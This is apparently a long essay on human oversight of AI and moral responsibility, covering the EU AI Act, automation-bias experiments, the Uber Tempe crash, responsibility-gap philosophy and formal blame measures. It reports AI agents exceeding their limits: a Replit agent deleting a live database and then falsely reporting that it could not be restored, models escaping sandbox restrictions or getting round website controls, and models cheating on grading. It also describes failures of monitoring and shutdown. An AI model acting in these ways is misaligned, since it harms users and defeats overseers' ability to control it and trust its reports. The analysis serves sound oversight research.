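The Act covers watching and stopping for all high-risk systems, but requires approval of each result only for identification. The overseer can decide against using a system in a particular case, but does not decide whether the organisation should use it at all.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Medsker and Virmani see the delay as part of a "regulatory retreat". Many of the worst failures of 2026 happened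 during training and testing. The delay makes no difference to systems still in the laboratory, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

### How well people oversee machines

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a competent person with the right information can catch a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have been testing this since long before language models. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments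 they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

Professionals also follow wrong suggestions that they believe come from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms by how likely they were to show cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still classified only 46% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

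Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT but did not have to follow it. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but knowing about automation bias, as Article 14 requires, did not make the doctors immune to it.

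AI systems in experiments like these make mistakes far more often than a product that anyone would buy. It is unclear whether this makes the experiments overstate or understate the problem of overreliance. A doctor whose AI system errs once in a thousand cases has good reason to trust it, and it seems harsh to call that trust a bias, but she is also less likely to be alert when it errs. As systems improve, the human reviewer may also become less accurate than the system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

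Policies built on human review were in doubt even before agents came into wide use. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, published *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He also concluded that the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials could say that a person had the last word. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. Experiments since then have strengthened the case for focusing on the decision whether to use a system.

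Medsker and Virmani similarly argue that a required approval step for AI agents often serves as a "liability shield", giving the organisation a legal defence and somebody to blame. For oversight to be real, they argue, the reviewer must know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether the result can be reversed. The reviewer also needs time to think, and the system itself must enforce a refusal. In 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a customer's live database despite instructions not to touch it, then wrongly told the customer that the data could not be restored. A technical block on changes would have prevented the deletion. The false report also shows that monitoring an agent is of little use when the agent is the main source of information about what it did.

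### The crash in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez had a clear oversight job as the safety driver in the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

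The board also found faults with the car and the company. The car's sensors detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software detected an emergency, it waited another second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it did little to check whether that person was paying attention.

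Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber in March 2019, after the company had settled with Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The public blames the operator for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to the Kiro outage, which Amazon attributed to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been broader than they should have been. They add that such operators also correct many small errors that nobody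 hears about, so the machine gets the credit for being reliable.

Vasquez fits the description only in part. Vasquez chose to watch television when the job was to pay attention, and so deserved some of the blame. But Uber could have predicted that a person alone for hours in a car that almost always drives itself will sooner or later stop paying attention, and it removed the colleague who might have noticed. It seems unfair that only one of the parties at fault faced a criminal court. Medsker and Virmani also go too far in saying that no human could have prevented the Kiro outage. No one could have interrupted the deletion in time, but whoever set the agent's permissions or wrote the two-person rule could have made it impossible.

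### Whether anyone could check a system in advance

If people monitor AI systems poorly, it would help to know beforehand that a system will do no harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) gives a mathematical argument that no general method can establish this. The argument is based on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

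The argument then supposes that somebody has a perfect harm-checker, a procedure that takes any program and input and always answers correctly whether running it would hurt people. Choose any harmless program T and any input for it. Now write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on its input.
2. If T finishes, do something harmful.

The new program hurts people if T finishes and hurts nobody if T runs forever. So the harm-checker's answer for the new program would also show whether T finishes. Since this works for every such T, the harm-checker would do what Turing proved impossible, so it cannot exist.

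The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. A more cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including many that are safe. People also need to judge only the AI systems they use, just as airlines need to know only about the aeroplanes they fly.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as people want. They argue that engineers should therefore build safety into a system, since they cannot count on checking for it afterwards. An engineer can produce a system known to be safe by starting with a limited set of operations, proving that each is safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. Melo and colleagues also want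 every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, so that engineers know it will stop.

Developers can easily limit the number of steps any AI agent takes, but proving that an agent is safe is much harder. To prove that an operation is safe, someone must first define harm precisely enough for a proof, and whether an email does harm can depend on who reads it. Today's leading models also aren't built from proven parts. Developers train them first and then test them, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains.

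A person can cut a system's power without predicting what it will do, so the theorem does not undermine stop buttons. It matters when people approve a system's actions or decide whether to use it, because they would like a guarantee beforehand. It is a poor excuse for developers, because a company that builds a system nobody can check has usually chosen to do so and could have built a more limited one.

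### The record of 2026

In 2026 several of these controls failed, most visibly at OpenAI. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company adopted its 30-minute limit for clearing an alert. Its monitoring tools also had to raise the alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The next serious test came on 20 September, when a research model in training that was supposed to work without access to the live internet found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with its task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen, and the run continued for another two and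 a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the August rule covered this alert, a person should have stepped in about two hours sooner. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in the *Beijing News*, reports that staff were confused about whether to pause.

So OpenAI was monitoring the run but did not stop it for two and a half hours. According to the same commentary, a later review found that the monitors had not properly flagged earlier attempts to reach outside services, and one monitoring system that might have caught them did not cover this training environment. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In its safety case, OpenAI had also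 assumed that the monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

OpenAI then used the power it still had, extending the pause from the one run to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. During the pause it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company's head of safety systems said this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence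 against unauthorised behaviour.

By November OpenAI was presenting its safeguards as a series of layers. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments for models in research, close monitoring when staff use them, and protection against misuse once they reach the public. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to stop the models if the system itself breaks down. This matters because in September a failed shutdown left a model running.

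Thirty-five seconds is fast, but the count starts only when somebody decides to intervene. In September the alert took 15 minutes, and if staff were then unsure whether to act, a faster switch would have saved little of the time that followed. The figure also doesn't account for damage that nobody notices. In June an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian website for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September. TechSpot reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened individual patients' records, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable, according to the *Beijing News* commentary. The Australian government never had any of the four kinds of control over the agent and depended entirely on a foreign company to monitor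 it, stop it and report the incident.

OpenAI discloses more of its failures than it has to, which may make it look worse than its competitors. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. Microsoft wants to make the models themselves obedient. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. If a model reliably followed it, other controls would matter less, but the Replit agent also had clear instructions and did not follow them.

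Most of this remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run. It calls full safety cases like those used in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star". Governments could make some of these decisions instead of the companies, but according to Condon, President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

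### Who is to blame when control fails

Approving, watching, stopping and deciding fail in different ways, and the blame falls differently in each case. If a clerk has the facts, enough time and the power to refuse, but approves a fraudulent payment without reading it, she alone is to blame. If she has no more chance to check than the doctor with 20 seconds for each scan, the blame passes to whoever designed her job. An organisation that gives her the post so that it can blame her does worse than if it had left the post empty.

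A watcher's lapses are easier to forgive because the experiments suggest that most people would miss things in that position. The organisation has less of an excuse, because it can read the research and then rotate staff, put two people on a shift or slow the machine down. But a watcher is still to blame for going well beyond ordinary inattention, as Vasquez did.

If an overseer presses the switch and nothing happens, she has done her part, and responsibility for the resulting harm lies with those who should have tested the switch. Responsibility is less clear when an overseer hesitates. If she has clear authority to stop a training run but watches it misbehave for two hours because stopping is expensive, she shares the blame. If she doesn't know whether she is allowed to stop it, or expects to lose her job if the alarm proves false, her managers put her in that position.

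Overseers rarely have any say in whether their organisation uses a system, so they can't be at fault for that decision, although they can refuse to go along with it or warn others. The organisation nearly always has the power to decide at the start. If it later loses that power because it can no longer work without the system, it is in much the same position as the drunk driver, because it had control when it made the choice and could foresee having less afterwards.

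The drunk driver's case also shows a limit to an organisation's responsibility. If somebody had secretly drugged him, no earlier choice of his would make him responsible. An organisation can likewise lose control through no fault of its own, even after testing its switches, training its overseers and giving them real authority. If no one else was at fault either, there may be nobody to blame.

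## Responsibility for harm that nobody controlled or foresaw

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that it would become common for organisations to lose control of a machine through no fault of their own, because everyone who might otherwise answer for a machine loses control of it when it learns. Most philosophers who write about blame for AI are still responding to this argument.

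### Machines that go on learning

Andreas Matthias starts from the two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, and treats knowledge as part of control. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who has this control. The operator learns from it what the machine will do in normal use, and by using the machine she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible, as the maker of the defective teddy bear was.

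Sometimes nobody has control over what a machine does. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It records what the ground it has crossed looked like and how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was acting on what it had learned on Mars. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the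 best possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

Matthias gives several reasons why better engineering won't solve the problem. Nobody can read directly what a neural network has learned, so engineers can only test how it behaves. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour may change after the tests. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Nobody can supervise a system that coordinates 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, because it handles too much too quickly.

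Some of this is out of date, because researchers can now read parts of what a network has stored, and a developer can stop a model from learning after release. But neither lets the developer predict everything a model will do in a situation they never tested.

Society can therefore either give up learning machines or accept some harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone. Matthias thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because simpler machines cannot do jobs such as medical diagnosis and traffic control. In a footnote, he concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", though many of his critics think it is the main one.

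### Sparrow's weapon

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war and reaches a stronger conclusion. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI system is flying the aircraft.

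The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely inaccurate. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, the officer does not control the choice, so blaming her for it is unfair. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because he doubts anyone could punish it.

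Matthias thought society would have to accept such cases, but Sparrow thinks armies must not. He argues that respect for an enemy requires someone to be answerable for the decision to kill him. Otherwise, he argues, the enemy is treated like vermin. Accidents happen in any war, so a few deaths for which nobody is responsible do not make a weapon unethical, but Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would help only for a while, because he expects combat to become too fast for people to take part in the decision.

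Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison also suggests a reply to him. When a child soldier kills a civilian, people blame the adult who gave the child a gun rather than concluding that nobody is to blame, and they may do so even if he gave no order to kill. An officer who sends out a weapon that she knows may massacre prisoners is in a similar position. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

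### Blame, explanation and the wish to punish

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several gaps. Suppose a city uses a private company's AI system to detect benefit fraud, and the system wrongly stops a widow's payments. There is a culpability gap if everyone involved has a good excuse, so that nobody deserves blame. There is a moral accountability gap if her caseworker cannot explain the decision to her because he does not understand it.

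The city also owes the public an explanation. It may be unable to give one if the company's analysts, whose work is harder to scrutinise, now make the real decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a public accountability gap. An active responsibility gap exists if the people who build and run the system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent such mistakes, or cannot or will not fulfil it, as when engineers think only about the technical benefits.

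Closing one of these gaps may leave another open. If the system gave clear reasons, the caseworker could explain the decision, but the mistake might still be nobody's fault. An active responsibility gap can also be evidence against a culpability gap, because engineers who could have prevented the mistake may deserve blame for never thinking about it.

The philosopher John Danaher has described a further problem, the retribution gap. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) summarises it as a mismatch between people's desire to hold someone responsible and the apparent fact that nobody is. The gap depends on how people react as well as on who deserves blame, so a harm that angers nobody leaves no retribution gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, warn that the public may look for a scapegoat, and an overseer who had no real control is an obvious candidate.

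### Replies to the argument

One reply is that blame traces back to an earlier decision, as it does for the drunk driver. Whoever sold the lift that left the executive on the 34th floor chose to sell a machine that was bound to make mistakes. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler compares using such machines to using trained dogs, whose owners can be responsible for how they use them. In his view, cases that this responsibility does not cover are accidents. Others argue that anyone who deploys a machine knowing that something could go wrong has accepted responsibility in advance.

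Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a traveller who knows her plane might crash is not responsible for her own death if it does. This example is not ideal because she is mainly risking her own life, but a woman who drives carefully to work also knows that she could kill somebody, and she is not to blame if a child runs out in front of her car. So knowing about a risk is not enough for responsibility, and the decision to take it must also have been wrong, perhaps because the risk was too high or the testing too brief.

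Tracing therefore leaves a responsibility gap only when the release was reasonable. This gap is much smaller than the one Matthias describes, and the break-in at Hugging Face probably falls outside it, since OpenAI had already had warnings.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that anything is missing even in the remaining cases. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that, for Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than society should tolerate. On this view, if the risk is low enough, any harm is an accident, and nobody should expect to find someone to blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues still answers for any wrong she commits. This is true, but she commits those wrongs herself, whereas if a machine cannot do wrong, its errors are more like the failure of a well-maintained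 bridge. The harder question for Hindriks and Veluwenkamp is who decides how much risk is tolerable, because the people who benefit from a machine are often not those it might hurt.

Königs doubts that a responsibility gap would matter much even if one existed. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, agree that a gap need not be a problem. One of Matthias's own examples supports this view. A system that detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist will sometimes alarm a healthy patient without anyone being at fault, but most people there would surely rather have the system than not.

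Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful. In principle, carelessness removes their excuse. But outsiders may be unable to tell a good excuse from a bad one, especially when the system is hard to understand and the company has most of the evidence. Since some harms may really be nobody's fault, people who are to blame can then avoid blame by claiming that theirs is such a case.

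Tigard believes that existing practices of blame are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the disagreement over responsibility gaps to an older one about what makes people responsible. On the traditional view, it is right to blame a person only if she is already responsible, through abilities such as control. The philosopher P. F. Strawson reversed this order in 1962, arguing that practices such as resentment and gratitude make people responsible. A gap is easy to describe on the traditional view but hard to describe on Strawson's. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who both held Strawson's view and believed in the gap.

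The obvious objection to Strawson's view is that toddlers would not become blameworthy even if most people started blaming them. Defenders of the view reply that blame must also be fitting. But it is hard to explain why blaming a toddler is not fitting without mentioning what the toddler can understand and control. If control matters here, it presumably matters for the makers of learning machines too, so Matthias's question still needs an answer.

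Another approach is to fill the gap by having someone deliberately take responsibility. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that people can do this for a machine's harm even if they were not at fault. Similarly, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing in the military could sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility for whatever a robot does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating and point out that the owner of a self-driving car holds no high office.

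They would instead hold users responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, so the user lends it her own right and must answer for what it does. But a user who could not have foreseen the harm seems no more blameworthy than a general who signed a blank cheque.

These proposals work better for some parts of responsibility than for others. A person can promise in advance to resign if something goes wrong. She can also promise to explain what happened, apologise and put things right, which a victim may care about more than blame. But agreeing to be resented doesn't make her deserve resentment, just as an innocent man doesn't become guilty by offering to go to prison in his brother's place. Compensation is easier to arrange. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest basing it on the partial control that many of the parties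 have, even if none has complete control.

### One careless firm and three

Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a responsibility gap from the problem of many hands. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was not very stable to begin with. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to say how much blame each deserved. Many hands can also produce a gap, if each person contributes so little that they hardly seem to deserve blame.

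A formula makes it possible to see how. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define how blameworthy an agent is for an outcome φ if it took action *a* when it could have taken action *a′*:

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi)=\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\times\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here δ is how much more likely *a* made the outcome than *a′* would have, or zero if *a* did not make it more likely. The costs of the two actions are *c(a)* and *c(a′)*. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest of the results.

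Suppose a firm releases an AI system without a safety test. The chance of serious harm is 10%, and a $3 million test would have cut it to 2%. Let *N* be $10 million. Then δ, the reduction in risk, is 0.08, and multiplying it by (10 − 3)/10 to account for the cost gives 0.056. Cancelling the release would have removed all the risk but cost $9 million, which gives 0.10 × (10 − 9)/10, or 0.01. The firm's degree of blameworthiness is the larger of the two values, 0.056.

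The figure looks low because the untested system would probably have done no harm. It is the same whether or not the harm occurs, and it does not depend on how many people are hurt, so it is more useful for comparing cases than for judging a single one. The probabilities can differ from the ones the firm believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings by what he would have believed if he had read them. A firm therefore can't lower its score by avoiding bad news. But if no available alternative would have seemed safer to a reasonable, well-informed firm, δ and the firm's blameworthiness are both zero, which is how this measure represents Matthias's gap.

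Suppose three firms supply the data, the model and the finished product, and each skips a $1 million test of its own part. The three tests together would have cut the risk of harm from 10% to 2%. One test alone would have cut it only to 9%, because the danger lies mostly in how the parts interact. Each firm correctly expects the others to skip their tests, and none can stop the release by pulling out, because the others would replace it.

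| Who is judged | Risk avoidable | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm responsible for the whole system | 8 points | $3 million | 0.056 |
| Each of three firms, taken alone | 1 point | $1 million | 0.009 |
| The three firms as a group | 8 points | $3 million | 0.056 |
| Each firm's equal share of the group's blame | – | – | about 0.019 |

The three firms' individual scores add up to 0.027, less than half the single firm's score, although the public faced the same risk. Each firm can truthfully say that its own test would have made little difference. The problem can get worse with more firms. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. All 100 overfish, each expecting the others to do the same, and each gets a score close to zero.

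*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) deals with this by judging the group first. It compares what happened with what the members could have achieved together, and counts the cost of coordinating as part of the cost of the alternative. Coordination is free in the table, but if it had cost $2 million, the group's score would have fallen to 0.04 and each firm's share to about 0.013. Fishermen with no common language would have a better excuse for failing to coordinate than firms that already negotiate contracts with each other.

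Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blame on joining, averaged over every order in which the group could form. This is the only method under which the shares add up to the group's total, names make no difference, and nobody's share falls when their contributions rise. Identical firms get equal shares, but firms that differ may get different ones. In an example about a committee that votes down a good bill, a member who could easily have changed her vote gets a share of 0.120, and one who would have found it harder gets 0.073.

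The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's blame sometimes cannot be divided into shares that add up to the whole, just as no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of a stew's flavour. For the three firms, however, dividing the blame seems fairer than judging each alone, which would let every firm use the others' carelessness as an excuse.

### Group decisions without a responsible member

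Other researchers ask whether a group could choose a way of making decisions that never leaves a bad outcome for which nobody is responsible. They often use a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever the others did. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with two factories on a river, where 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory dumps 10 kg, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each dumps 20 kg at the same time, neither is responsible, because the other's waste alone would have killed the fish.

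Voting can have a similar effect. Suppose three directors vote separately on whether an AI model is secure, accurate and fair, and the company releases it if a majority approves it on each point. Each director thinks the model fails on just one point, and each objects to a different one. Every point passes by two votes to one, and the company releases a model that all three consider unfit.

Braham and van Hees studied such decisions in 2018. They used a looser test, based on whether a person failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. Even so, they proved that a procedure can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. In the example, one director might be responsible for the security problem and another for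 the unfairness, but nobody for the release as a whole.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that procedures not covered by this result can avoid gaps if people act in a fixed order and know what the others have already done. Its example is a dance team of one woman and two men, each with a red, a white and a blue costume. The woman and at least one of the men must wear the same colour. If they choose independently and turn up in three different colours, nobody could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man could have matched her, and each can blame the other.

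Having people decide one after another does not always make someone responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Neither can guarantee that the prisoner lives, whoever decides first, so neither is responsible under the strict test if both refuse and he turns out to have been innocent. A company creates the same problem if two managers must agree to shut down a dangerous AI system. If either manager can shut it down alone, both are responsible for leaving it running.

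When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for that gap. Suppose two factories each have 20 kg of waste, and the second decides what to do after seeing what the first has done. If the first dumps its waste, the fish die, and neither factory could have guaranteed their survival. But if the first had held back, the second would have had a clear choice and been fully responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call the first factory's responsibility for the gap second-order responsibility. They prove that if each member of a group acts once and in order, somebody is always responsible at some level, though it may take as many levels as there are members. For example, if a conference chair never assigns a paper to a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible when nobody reads it, but the chair is responsible for that gap. An executive who gives nobody the authority to stop an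 AI system is in much the same position.

Companies may find it hard to check for gaps in responsibility in advance. Jiang and Naumov prove that the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists expect has no fast solution, and that it gets harder with each further level of responsibility. A committee of five can check every possibility, but this is impractical for hundreds of people and AI agents.

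A more basic limit of the strict test is that it measures control and ignores knowledge. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, an uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The uncle counts as responsible because driving on would certainly have prevented the collision, while the lorry driver could not have stopped in time. Few people would blame the uncle for braking. Similarly, a company can arrange its approvals so that one person can always stop an AI system, but she may have no reason to do so until the harm is done.

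## Intentional agency and free will in AI systems

If nobody who built, deployed or used an AI system is to blame for a harm, the only remaining candidate for blame is the system. Most philosophers rule it out because they think machines cannot act for reasons and are not free. To act for reasons, a system needs something like beliefs and goals, and researchers have begun to look for these inside AI models. Freedom is harder to look for because philosophers disagree about what it requires, even in people.

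### Three ways to explain a chess move

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" for predicting what something will do. Suppose a chess computer's opponent leaves a queen undefended. Someone taking the physical stance would work out the computer's next move from the voltages in its chips and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but would take far longer than the game. Someone taking the design stance would assume that the program works as intended and follow its instructions, looking several moves ahead, scoring each position and choosing the move that leads to the best score. Someone taking the intentional stance would ignore the workings, treat the computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and predict that it will take the queen. This is by far the quickest method, but it fails if the program has a bug.

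For Dennett, anything that people can predict usefully and in detail from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that this makes agency depend on the observer. He treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but not the ability itself. This matters for responsibility, because whether a machine is responsible for a death should not depend on how observers find it convenient to describe the machine.

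List attributes free choice to a system only if viewing it as an agent that makes choices is clearly better than the alternatives. This standard rules out a thermostat, because describing its sensor and switch is simpler than saying it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, and explains just as much. List thinks the standard also rules out the chess computer, because a rule that assigns one move to each position would explain its play without mentioning choices. This is less convincing, because nobody could write out such a rule for every position, and the short way to state it is that the program picks the move with the highest score, which sounds a lot like a goal. List raises this difficulty in a footnote. Since he accepts that agency comes in degrees, it may be better to call the chess computer a very narrow agent.

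A chatbot is more flexible, and the easiest way to predict its answer is usually to ask what a helpful, well-read person would say. But because it learned from human writing, it would probably sound as if it had beliefs and goals even if it had none. *Interrogating artificial agency*, which discusses ChatGPT, therefore argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires evidence about how it is built as well as how it behaves. A chatbot also does nothing until somebody writes to it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues from this kind of dependence that machines act only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List answers that a hibernating animal is still an agent, even though its agency is dormant.

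The case for explaining an AI system's behavior by its beliefs is strongest for agents that work on a task for hours or days. OpenAI said its models kept attacking Hugging Face after most of them had the right answers because they falsely believed the grading program would check how they had got them. Their training may explain why they tended to cheat, but not why they carried on after cheating had worked. The false belief does explain this, provided that they really had it.

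### Whether language models believe anything

John Searle objected that a computer's symbols, like the blue line that stands for a river on a map, mean something only because people give them a meaning. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers back, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does.

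A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole may understand what he doesn't. Dennett made a similar point about people, in a passage that List quotes: "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else". The robots are cells, none of which understands anything. An AI agent's states are also more closely tied to the world than a map is. If a password stops working, the agent tries something else without anyone having to interpret the failure for it. Searle answered a similar point about robots by saying that signals from a camera would only be more symbols. Even if he is right that machines never mean anything in the way people do, they might have states that function as beliefs, which is all that List's account of agency requires.

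In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to statistical patterns without reference to meaning. A model learns by predicting the next word, so on this view truth plays no role in the process.

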